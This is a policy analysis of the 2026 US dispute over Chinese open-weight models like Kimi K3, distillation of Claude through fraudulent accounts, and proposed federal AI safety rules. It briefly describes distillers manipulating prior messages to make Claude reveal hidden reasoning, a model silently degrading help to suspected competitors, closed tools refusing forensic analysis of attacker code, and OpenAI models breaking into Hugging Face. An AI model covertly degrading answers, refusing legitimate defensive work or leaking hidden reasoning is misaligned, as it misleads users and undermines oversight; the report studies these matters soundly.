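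The leading American labs' requests are harder to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic warned officials about open-weight models, but Axios did not report that either had requested a ban. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly, but the company had not explained how this would work. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thought the labs would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. But a lab that sincerely thought the models were dangerous would also lobby, so lobbying alone does not show which motive a lab has.

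Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, made an openly economic case. He wrote that open-weight models discourage investment in better ones and that, if they came to dominate, governments would end up supplying AI as a public service. Stout replied that free substitutes pose little threat to companies selling the best models if customers still want those models, and that losing customers who don't is ordinary competition. He did not address the case where a free copy appears before the original developer has recovered its costs, which would worry investors even if customers wanted the best model. This dispute is about who should pay for research, and neither side's argument shows whether K3 was dangerous.

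### The letter of July 24

Startups were the first to organize. On July 22, nearly 200 of them used the new Little Tech Association to ask President Trump and two senior officials for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

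Two days later, 25 companies and other organizations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open-weight models let organizations use advanced AI without training their own, paying top prices for every task, depending on one provider or giving up control of their data. They said competition between many developers would lower prices and spread the gains from AI. They asked the government to expand startups' access to computing, invest in shared training data and avoid "premature restrictions". They also asked it to treat ordinary distillation as a legitimate technique and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower legal means. They did not mention China or K3.

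On safety, the signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that many outside researchers can find and fix problems a closed developer might miss. They added that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

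That reply addresses whether open release does more good than harm overall, but not how to decide when a particular model is too dangerous to release. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for a product that its maker can withdraw after the first accident, but the signatories concede that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed the letter over the following weekend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. By August 2 it had 235 signatories, including Amazon, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Willison credits Microsoft with organizing the letter, though most accounts credit Nvidia.

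### What the signatories sell

Most of the first 25 signatories are in the position of Stigler's butter makers, because they sell something customers need more of, or can afford more of, when models are cheap.

| What they sell | First signatories | How cheap open-weight models help them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell Technologies | More organizations buy machines to run models |
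| Cloud computing and business software | Microsoft, IBM, Box, Palantir, ServiceNow | Customers run models on their services, and AI features cost less to provide |
| AI applications, security and communications | CrowdStrike, Perplexity, Replit, Telnyx | They pay less for the models in their products |
| Open-weight models, or a place to share them | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Their business depends on open release |
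| Money for startups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | The companies they fund have lower costs |
| Other things, including browsers, model rankings and minerals | American Innovators Network, Arena, Linux Foundation, Mariana Minerals, Mozilla | Smaller or less direct gains |

Nvidia has the largest interest in the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic are big customers but are trying to depend less on its chips, partly by designing their own. Forlini (2026) suggests in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that users of open-weight models could eventually become Nvidia's main customers. Nvidia offers K3 in its online catalogue and lists its Blackwell chips as the supported hardware. It has also called for looser controls on chip sales to China, arguing that these sales keep China dependent on American technology, while the leading labs tend to want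 tighter controls (Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*).

Replit, which sells a platform for building software, had found K3 "pretty exceptional" at design in early tests. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models would put welcome pressure on prices. Reflection is a less obvious signatory because it develops American open-weight models, and a ban on Chinese ones alone would remove its strongest competitors. But the letter defended open weights in general, which Reflection needs, and did not commit signatories to defending Chinese models in particular.

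OpenAI and Google make most of their AI income from closed models, so their signatures are more surprising. Neither had signed on July 24, which quickly became news. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared the government would decide which models a company could sell. Officials had been closely involved in the release of Sol, and in June they had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market. The letter also left room for the action OpenAI wanted against unlawful distillation. The two companies therefore gave up little by signing, and doing so isolated their main rival.

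Anthropic had as strong a commercial reason to want K3 gone as any company in the dispute. It had released no open-weight models. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public while its customers kept paying premium prices, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Kratsios had also named its model as the one that Moonshot copied.

### Amodei's reply

In the statement Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He acknowledged that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

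He argued that a ban would not address his two main fears. The first was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government might train its most dangerous model in secret, so it would not matter whether American companies could use its public ones. The second fear was that criminals or terrorists would use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open-weight models might make this easier because their developers cannot monitor or withdraw them, but the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

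He asked for these measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country, should undergo mandatory safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

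Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customer control. He disagreed that open release necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccinating a population takes years. He wanted to use tests to answer such questions.

Critics pointed out that Anthropic had recently made an argument much like the letter's. In June the government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic, which could not easily enforce the order, switched both models off for everyone. It objected that other companies' models had the same capability, which implies that the order took a tool from lawful users without stopping anyone else. The Next Web, which raised the comparison, also noted that Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it controlled, which differs from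 giving away one it could never take back. Amodei's case against a ban rests on the same reasoning as Anthropic's objection in June, so he was consistent on that point.

### Whether his measures would amount to a ban

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, had made the critics' main argument two weeks before Amodei's reply. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) called Anthropic's campaign against Chinese distillation regulatory capture. American companies that host or adapt open models depend on a continuing supply of better versions. If Washington punished the Chinese developers that make most of them, he wrote, it would amount to a wholesale ban. He also thought a company with models as powerful as Anthropic's should be able to stop outsiders from harvesting their outputs.

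After the reply, Mike Masnick made a related argument in Techdirt (2026). He accused Amodei of refusing to ban good open models while asking the government to ban the conditions that produce them. He acknowledged that the proposed tests would also apply to Claude, but thought this weakened the case for the distillation measure. He argued that a test would detect a dangerous ability however the developer obtained it, so cracking down on distillation would only hurt cheaper competitors. He also expected compulsory testing to become an expensive routine that only the largest companies could manage.

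Amodei's own estimate partly answers Lambert. Amodei wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Without it they would presumably fall further behind, but they would still release models, and people could keep using those they had already downloaded. Weaker models can also attract customers, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did while scoring 13 points below K3. Preventing distillation would therefore be milder than a ban, though it would protect the American labs' premium prices, because customers pay those prices for the lead. How much milder depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on distillation, which the two sides also dispute.

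Masnick's point about distillation holds for Amodei's second fear but not for his first. American safety tests won't reach a model that the Chinese military trains in secret, though slowing Chinese developers might affect it. The Chinese military has shown interest in Chinese models. In July, a tender for an army cyber training center required bidders to include DeepSeek, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But slowing a rival country's whole industry is a much broader aim than removing dangerous products, and it would help Anthropic's sales whether or not it improved anyone's security.

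Government testers had already provided some evidence that testing need not burden small developers. The British and American AI institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after K3's release and four days before the weights were due. They found K3 significantly worse at cyberattacks than the best American models. They ran only a few tests, and a mandatory program would have to cover biology and much else. Still, the assessment shows that a government can test an open-weight model itself before the weights are released, so a small developer need not pay for the testing.

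Setting the pass mark is harder. If testers considered what people could do after removing the safeguards, as under California's SB 1047, an open-weight model would fail at a level of ability where a closed one passes, and above some threshold the test would rule out open release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests letting any model into the American market if it passes the same assessments. But a Chinese developer whose model failed could still post the weights at home. American businesses would then lose the model while attackers could still use it, which is Amodei's own objection to a ban. He acknowledged that testing would work only if it were global and China took part, which he thought possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

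### Exclusion, extension and no rule

The leading firm in the invented example profits most when its rivals are kept out, less when they face the same rule it does, and least when there is no rule. Amodei publicly rejected the first option and asked for the second, with tests that Anthropic would also have to pass. His other two measures do not fit this ranking so neatly. They would leave Chinese models legal but make them harder to build, and they would cost Anthropic almost nothing. Fewer chip sales to China might even leave more chips for American labs. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, both measures raise rivals' costs.

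K3 does not seem to have changed Anthropic's position. Amodei had described the same two fears in an essay six months earlier, and Anthropic was already campaigning against distillation when K3 came out. OpenAI's position changed more. Sixteen months after suggesting a ban on some Chinese models, it signed a letter against restricting open weights. In the same month its spokesperson asked for a framework to evaluate new models, which is closer to extension.

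Nvidia and the application companies would benefit most from having no rule on open-weight models, so their interests are enough to explain their opposition to restrictions. They would have none of the duties that Amodei proposed for developers, and they did not offer to share the cost if a released model helped an attacker. Each coalition mostly asked for measures that would hurt the other's business. Tighter chip controls would reduce Nvidia's sales, while unrestricted Chinese models were already taking business from closed developers.

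### The disclosure plan and the congressional inquiry

The federal framework that followed in August set up a voluntary process for reviewing models before release and did not restrict Chinese ones. By late November the administration had taken no action against Chinese developers. On November 18 Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, AsiaOne, 2026). Officials hoped to discourage use without restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support.

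Disclosure is much milder than a ban, and it could fill a gap. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on one of Moonshot's models, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognized it. But a website notice would identify a model's country of origin without showing whether it was safe. Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and Thomson Reuters uses a heavily retrained version inside its own systems. Both would presumably have to publish the same kind of notice as a company that sent its customers' data to China. If the aim were to inform customers, the rule would cover every model's origin and where it runs.

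The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese models since April, before K3's release. They began with Airbnb and Anysphere and added DoorDash in July. In a joint report on November 20, their Republican chairmen compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's equipment and warned that the models would also be slow and expensive to remove (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

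Some of the committees' own evidence weakens the comparison. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on a significant scale. It estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb's Qwen assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, but neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid Chinese developers anything. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer disappears. The committees acknowledged that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China.

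The chairmen's stronger argument was about future versions. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licenses, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. A company that has built its products around Qwen might find the next version expensive or unavailable. That concern is reasonable, although closed American models pose a similar risk, as Anthropic's customers learned in June.

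The committees' 12 recommendations included barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with some waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). They also proposed listing the AI models inside each product and systematically evaluating Chinese models. These remedies are narrower than a general ban, so Airbnb could keep its assistant, and they resemble Britain's early limits on Huawei.

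Their first recommendation was a national effort to build American open-weight models. The committees found that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones, and that American developers offered nothing to match the Chinese combination of price and performance. The recommendation would not suit OpenAI or Anthropic, because a cheap American open-weight model would also take customers from closed models. The chairmen consulted frontier AI developers during the inquiry, but this recommendation is some evidence that they did not simply adopt those companies' wishes. Part of their evidence is in a classified annex, so the public cannot check all of it, as with the 2012 report on Huawei.

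### What independent tests covered

The British and American test of K3 is the best independent evidence in the dispute, because the testers had no model to sell and could have reported the opposite result. It did not fully support either coalition. K3 was well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks, which counts against treating its release as an emergency. But K3 was also the most capable open-weight model they had tested, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The test covered only hacking and could not measure whether open release helps defenders more than attackers, a point on which Nvidia and Amodei disagreed.

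Each side relied mainly on examples to argue that question. Amodei pointed to the gap between designing a virus and vaccinating against it. Defenders of open release cited a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, American closed tools refused to analyze the attackers' code, so GLM-5.2 did the forensic work and reviewed more than 17,000 actions.

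## The campaign against distillation

Nvidia's July letter and Amodei's reply disagreed about how to regulate open-weight models, but both treated some distillation as legitimate and some as unlawful copying. Neither settled how much of Chinese models' ability comes from copying. That share determines whether stopping distillation would slow China's AI development or mainly protect American companies' prices.

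### How one model learns from another

A developer writes many prompts in an area where another company's model is strong, such as debugging code. It sends them to that model, called the teacher, and saves the answers and any reasoning the teacher shows. It then trains its own weaker model, the student, to respond to the same prompts with similar text. The teacher can also score several answers written by the student, and further training then makes the student more likely to give the kind that scored well.

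Distillation costs less than developing a model independently because the teacher's developer has already paid for the experts, failed experiments and computing behind the teacher's answers. The student's developer still needs its own chips, engineers and partly trained model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that distillation can speed up or skip some phases of development but cannot copy a whole model, since that would require its weights. Helen Toner leads a Georgetown University center on technology and security and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

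Much distillation is routine. Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics often train on commercial models' answers. Toner told the senators that people mostly accept the academic work as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. The usual test for acceptable use therefore depends on competition, not on the student model's safety.

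The American companies complain about mass querying through false accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers went through proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Some services also used stolen credit cards and stolen customer credentials.

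### The allegations and the replies

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers would be unlikely to do that, but only Anthropic and its partners can see the underlying records.

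The same month, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect its models' outputs. Google also reported a rise in such attempts but named nobody. All three companies compete with the firms they accused or suspected, but three separate reports of similar behavior are stronger evidence than one.

In an April 23 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused groups based mainly in China of "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports. The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

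On June 10 Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a news report carried by Euronext. That averages about 640,000 a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

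By September Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests from its customers to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

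This account does not quite match Kratsios's July accusation that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot sent most of those customer requests to Opus, an older line of models. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes was by Z.AI, also called Zhipu, which gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Kratsios may have had other information, but Anthropic's published evidence is stronger for a campaign against Claude than for his claim about K3.

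On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency published their own advisory. It named six Chinese companies and said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not accuse Beijing of directing them. None of the six responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The denials were general and did not offer another explanation for the traffic.

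### How much of a rival's ability it explains

The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the accused companies build models. They also pointed out that DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of distilled data. In April, Toner saw strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they kept up. The other reasons she listed were their own research talent, leaked trade secrets and access to hardware.

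The number of exchanges alone does not show how much distillation helps. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion words if each contained 2,000, which is a guess. Toner put the text used to train a frontier model at several trillion words. Distilled answers could not replace that general training, but developers use them mostly at later stages, where a small amount of good material can matter a lot. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can produce significant gains in coding and reasoning.

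Outsiders have found evidence that distillation is widespread but have not measured its effect. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the distilled data and comparing the two. The Chinese developers could do that but have little reason to publish the results.

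Recent delays give a rough indication of how much distillation matters. Z.AI planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, a person familiar with the matter told reporters. The same person expected new American limits on overseas computing to push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that computing entirely (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). These anonymous accounts suggest that distillation matters and that chips may matter more. The chip rule took effect on November 19, only weeks after Anthropic's new safeguards, so any later slowdown will be hard to attribute to either one.

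Anthropic uses the allegations to argue for chip controls. It says that people who see Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed overlook how much of it was copied, and that copying on this scale itself requires advanced chips. This could be true, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which would gain from chip controls and favored them before it published the allegations.

### Theft, a rival state and missing safeguards

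Anthropic made three complaints together in February: that Chinese developers had taken its work, that they could pass the resulting abilities to China's military and intelligence services, and that their copies were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. These complaints would not all apply if someone else did the copying.

| Complaint | An American firm copies Claude and makes the copy safe | A Chinese firm builds an equally capable model without copying |
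|---|---|---|
| Theft of property | Remains | Disappears |
| Help to a rival state | Disappears | Remains |
| Loss of safeguards | Disappears | Remains if the model has weak safeguards |

Only the property complaint depends on the copying itself. The two security complaints are about what a Chinese model can do and how well its developer protects it. Distillation worsens those problems to the extent that it gets a capable model to China sooner, so the strength of both complaints depends on how much sooner, which nobody has measured.

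Even the property complaint combines several claims. Using stolen credit cards is fraud whoever does it. Breaking Anthropic's terms of service is a breach of contract. It is much less clear whether a model's answers are its developer's property. Toner thought recreating a competitor's training data could count as taking trade secrets, while Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favors sanctions, calls the question novel and unsettled.

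American developers also trained their models on text scraped from the internet, sometimes apparently against the wishes of the sites that published it. Elon Musk replied to the February allegations by calling Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". The Just Security essay responds that the Chinese firms used tens of thousands of false accounts, and that people can sue American companies in American courts. It then bases its case on national security, not on the companies' innocence. That position is reasonable, but it abandons the argument that the government should act because somebody took Anthropic's property.

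An American company that copied Claude would still violate Anthropic's terms, which forbid anyone to use Claude to develop competing models. In June Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would enforce this by limiting its help without telling the user, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Willison (2026) believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent measures of this kind. A company may choose not to train its competitors, but that is an ordinary commercial interest, which would apply equally to a California startup with a safe model.

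Distillation does not automatically pass on the teacher model's safeguards, but the student's developer can add its own. If the developer publishes the weights, people can remove those safeguards, whether or not the model was distilled. Anthropic and the officials also meant different things by "safeguards". Anthropic was worried about bioweapons and cyberattacks, while Kratsios mentioned guardrails meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

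In Anthropic's experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject, because better general reasoning carries over to those subjects. If this result holds up, a company cannot prevent the harm just by blocking questions about viruses.

### Whether companies can stop it themselves

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on July 23 that "in terms of solving" distillation, "ultimately, there is a technical question". Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) notes that OpenAI was also pressing the government to act. A company that can secure its own service has a weaker case for asking the government to punish the people who get in.

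Just Security doubts that the campaign can stop distillation, because banned accounts come back within hours and a developer that succeeds gains a great deal while risking almost nothing. Stricter defenses can also harm legitimate customers, who can look like distillers. The federal agencies suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that an innocent customer would then get worse answers and never find out.

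Anthropic's results since then support Brockman. In October it reported that new measures had cut the data distillers could harvest by about 90 to 99 percent (Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026)). One measure protects Claude's reasoning, which customers receive in encrypted form and send back so that Claude can continue a long task. Distillers had learned to rewrite the earlier messages and then get Claude to print its hidden reasoning. The service now checks whether anything before the reasoning has changed, and returns an error if it has (Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*). The check also forced some honest developers to rebuild software that shortened long conversations by editing them. Anthropic also admits to blocking harmless requests, in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases.

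In February Anthropic wrote that no company could solve the problem alone, so the October figures somewhat weaken its request for help, but they do not show that the problem is over. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's lost 90 percent of its 151 million exchanges, it would still have about 15 million, nearly as many as the three companies in the February disclosure had together. Anthropic also cannot block a developer that buys transcripts from someone else, as it says the Chinese company SenseTime did.

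Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share information about these campaigns through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Toner recommended that the Justice Department clarify how much they can share without breaking antitrust law. Truckers once won an antitrust exemption that let them agree on rates. A narrow permission to share attack data would be much easier to defend than that, as long as the companies did not also use it to agree on which lawful customers to refuse.

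### Sanctions and legislation

As of mid-November, distillation was not illegal. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that existing export controls did not cover it either. In 2025 a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies urged Congress to criminalize intentional distillation that breaks a company's terms. A bipartisan Senate bill described by Urwin (2026), in *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, would tighten controls on chip technology, but this would affect distillers only indirectly.

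The administration has threatened more than it has done. It nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List for helping China's military and intelligence services but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the administration had not listed any company for distillation or issued a general policy on it.

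Just Security proposes three stages of penalties. The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The president would then declare an emergency and bar American cloud companies from supplying the three companies with computing power for training. If they still continued distillation, the Treasury would block their assets and their dealings with Americans. Each stage would include conditions for lifting the penalties.

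Z.AI's record is a reason to doubt the first stage. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping China's military. Eighteen months later, by Anthropic's count, Z.AI ran more than 3.4 million exchanges through Claude in 17 days. It also kept releasing models that Americans could download, including GLM-5.2. The listing may have made it harder for Z.AI to get chips, but it didn't stop the distillation or the downloads.

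### Who would bear a rule against distillation

The leading labs began campaigning against distillation after DeepSeek emerged as a rival. Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting data through OpenAI's service in 2024, but OpenAI didn't publicize the problem until early 2025, around the time DeepSeek's cheap model shook the market. Anthropic already wanted chip controls, and distillation gave it another argument for them. Distillation also grew, so the timing does not show that the companies exaggerated the problem.

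Sanctions would target Chinese firms but would also hurt others. Just Security expects the larger costs of its second and third stages to fall on businesses and governments that have built Chinese AI into their work. The third stage could also penalize foreign cloud companies that keep serving the listed developers. A general law against copying a competitor's model would bind American labs too, but a company in the lead has little to copy and would lose almost nothing. Toner suggested a more demanding test of the labs' good faith, telling senators that the companies should not use their intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold safety test results or information about how far AI is speeding up their own research.

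The three agencies' advisory makes it hard to dismiss the allegations as marketing, because the agencies have no product to sell. They do have an interest in competing with China. Toner and Reuters also found good evidence that distillation happens. None of these sources measured how much ability it transfers, which the security argument depends on.

Measures aimed at the fraud itself are narrower than sanctions on whole companies. Just Security's second stage includes sanctions on the proxy operators who run the false accounts and the individual engineers who direct the campaigns. Combined with better defenses, these sanctions could make Claude harder to copy without affecting an American startup that uses a Chinese model it has already downloaded.

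## Which models a federal safety rule would cover

Measures against distillation would mainly affect Chinese developers. A rule requiring safety tests could apply to any developer, and who gains from it depends largely on which models it covers. In August 2026 the White House was finishing a voluntary testing plan that reportedly left out open-weight models. Members of Congress were drafting binding rules that would cover different sets of models.

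### The White House exemption

President Trump signed an executive order on catastrophic risks from AI on June 2. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the order in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* as a turn toward oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security. On August 4, White House officials met staff from the leading technology companies to go over the framework that followed, a voluntary review of the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Citing three unnamed people, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review would concentrate on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models. The White House had not yet published the framework.

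Dahlkamp and colleagues did not identify who had argued for the exemption. The startups in the Little Tech Association and the companies that signed Nvidia's letter had asked officials in late July not to restrict open-weight models, and they got what they wanted within two weeks. That doesn't prove they caused the exemption, because some White House advisers had been blocking rules on open-weight models since 2025.

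The exemption also had a practical justification. Officials need a closed developer's cooperation to examine its model before release, but they can download an open-weight model and test it themselves, though only once everyone else can download it too. Open models were also less capable than the best closed ones. In July, British and American testers had found Kimi K3 well behind at cyberattacks, the risk the framework addressed.

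The firm in the invented example did worst under a rule that did not cover its rivals, earning 220. The White House plan has the same coverage but costs companies much less, since they can decline to take part. If the review cost 10 instead of 100 and the same 20 customers left, the firm would earn 310, compared with 320 without any review. Almost all of its loss would come from having a cheap rival, which the plan neither caused nor prevented. The exemption would matter far more if Congress made the same coverage binding and the tests expensive.

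The closed developers' public positions differed. The exemption contradicts Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had asked nine days earlier for tests of every sufficiently capable model. It fits better with the view of OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who wanted rules only for the few most capable laboratories. Google had signed Nvidia's letter defending open weights.

### The proposals in Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a heavily revised version of its safety provisions in the House as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. Anthropic was also circulating a draft, which Politico published on October 16.

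| Proposal | What brings a developer or model under it | Who checks | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Auditors with a federal license | Overrides laws aimed at AI model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Computing used in training, then revenue and AI spending | Independent auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Bars state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
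| Senate draft (September) | The most advanced capabilities | In dispute | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | For a blocking order, a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Registered evaluators | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

The June draft would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and hire a licensed verifier, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Verifiers would have judged whether a developer followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about these audits and about the data developers would have to share. Safety advocates objected to how much state law the draft would override. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework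 anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good for that reason.

The sponsors then narrowed that clause. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill describes the clause as aimed at laws closely related to the bill, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In a statement posted by Capitol Releases, the policy director of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the change. But the July bill also dropped the three-year limit, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, complained that the bill would permanently restrict the states.

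The Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. According to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were the American companies with models advanced enough to be covered. The senators had not agreed on who would run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

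None of this was close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

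### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

The leading closed developers already wanted federal rules before K3 arrived. In June OpenAI published a plan to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. The plan would also have strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing group, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would have required little extra work from a company that already had to prepare for those laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the states' strictest proposals had failed, while modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, had passed.

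Anthropic's October draft drew more criticism because the company had built its reputation on asking for strict rules. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal judge, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

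Critics mainly complained that the draft made a dangerous model much harder to stop than the FRONTIER Act did, and that it set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws had been "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part.

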